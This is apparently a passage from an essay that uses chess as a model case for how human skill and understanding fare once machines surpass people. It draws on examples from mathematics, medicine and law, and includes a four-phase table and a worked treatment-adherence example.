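The last row is constant. Gowers found by experiment that this happens for every power, and that the constant for nth powers is n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He didn't prove the theorem, but he learned a lot. A hint to look at the differences would have been excellent advice for him at that age, when a complete proof would have been useless to him.

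The comparison with chess fails on the first condition. Tournament players can't use an engine during a game, but mathematicians can keep asking AI for the next proof. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. He regards formally verified machine proofs as an addition to their tools. This is a good answer for someone who needs to know that a theorem is true, because they can safely use a verified theorem without trusting whoever found it, but it's less helpful to someone who wants to know why the theorem is true.

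In the other response, the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees that the purpose of mathematics is understanding but notes that universities and journals have long rewarded producing papers. That weakens the signatories' complaint about the companies more than their point about understanding. If mathematicians judge one another by the number of results, they too have treated a proxy for understanding as the goal.

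### Chess as a model for medicine and law

Anicker makes a broader claim, that chess can serve as a model case for fields such as medicine and law. He doesn't mean that chess is typical. It is one of the first activities in which machines became thoroughly superior, so researchers can observe changes there that other fields may only be starting to go through. He divides the process into four phases:

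| Phase | Relation between people and machines | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine is too weak to be useful | Before the 1980s |
| 2 | People do better with the machine than without it | 1980s and 1990s |
| 3 | The machine is better overall, but people can still improve its work | From 1997 to about 2017 |
| 4 | People can no longer improve the machine's work | Since about 2017 |

The scheme is useful because it separates the point when a machine overtakes people from the point when people no longer add anything to the machine. The boundary between the last two phases is less certain than it looks in the table. According to the analysis of freestyle games described earlier, engines alone already played about as well by 2013 as the teams of 2007–08.

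One objection is that chess survived because people want to watch people. Spectators care whether Gukesh finds the winning move, even though any phone could find it. Radiologists have no such audience. Anicker accepts this as a limit of his argument. He expects people to keep their place in activities such as sport, art and religion, where human participation is valuable in itself, but to find it much harder where only the outcome matters. He writes that an accurate diagnosis matters most in radiology.

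The objection shows that chess is a poor guide to whether doctors or lawyers will keep their jobs. It is a weaker objection to the lesson about advice, because an amateur with no audience still has to play the next move. In medicine, that lesson applies only to some tasks. Reading a scan ends with the diagnosis, so the most accurate reader should do it. The lesson is more relevant to a treatment that a patient manages at home, because the patient has to continue without the doctor, much as a chess player has to continue without the engine.

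Suppose a demanding treatment works for 90% of patients who follow it exactly but only 40% of those who don't, and a simpler one works for 75% however closely they follow it. If 60% of patients manage the demanding treatment, it works for 70% overall (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%), so a doctor who can't tell in advance who will manage it should prescribe the simpler one. The demanding treatment is better only if more than 70% of patients can follow it exactly. Unlike the player choosing between A and B, though, the patient can often phone the doctor when something goes wrong.

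Anicker mentions law only as a possible case and doesn't work it out. The same distinction would apply between a contract, which a machine could draft from start to finish, and a hearing, where a lawyer must answer the judge's questions unaided. For the hearing, a slightly weaker argument that the lawyer fully understands could be the better recommendation. This would be hard to confirm from results. Anicker notes that the Elo rating is an unusually clear measure of chess skill, and Hamade and colleagues could play thousands of games with each partner, but a court hears a case once, so nobody learns how the other argument would have done.
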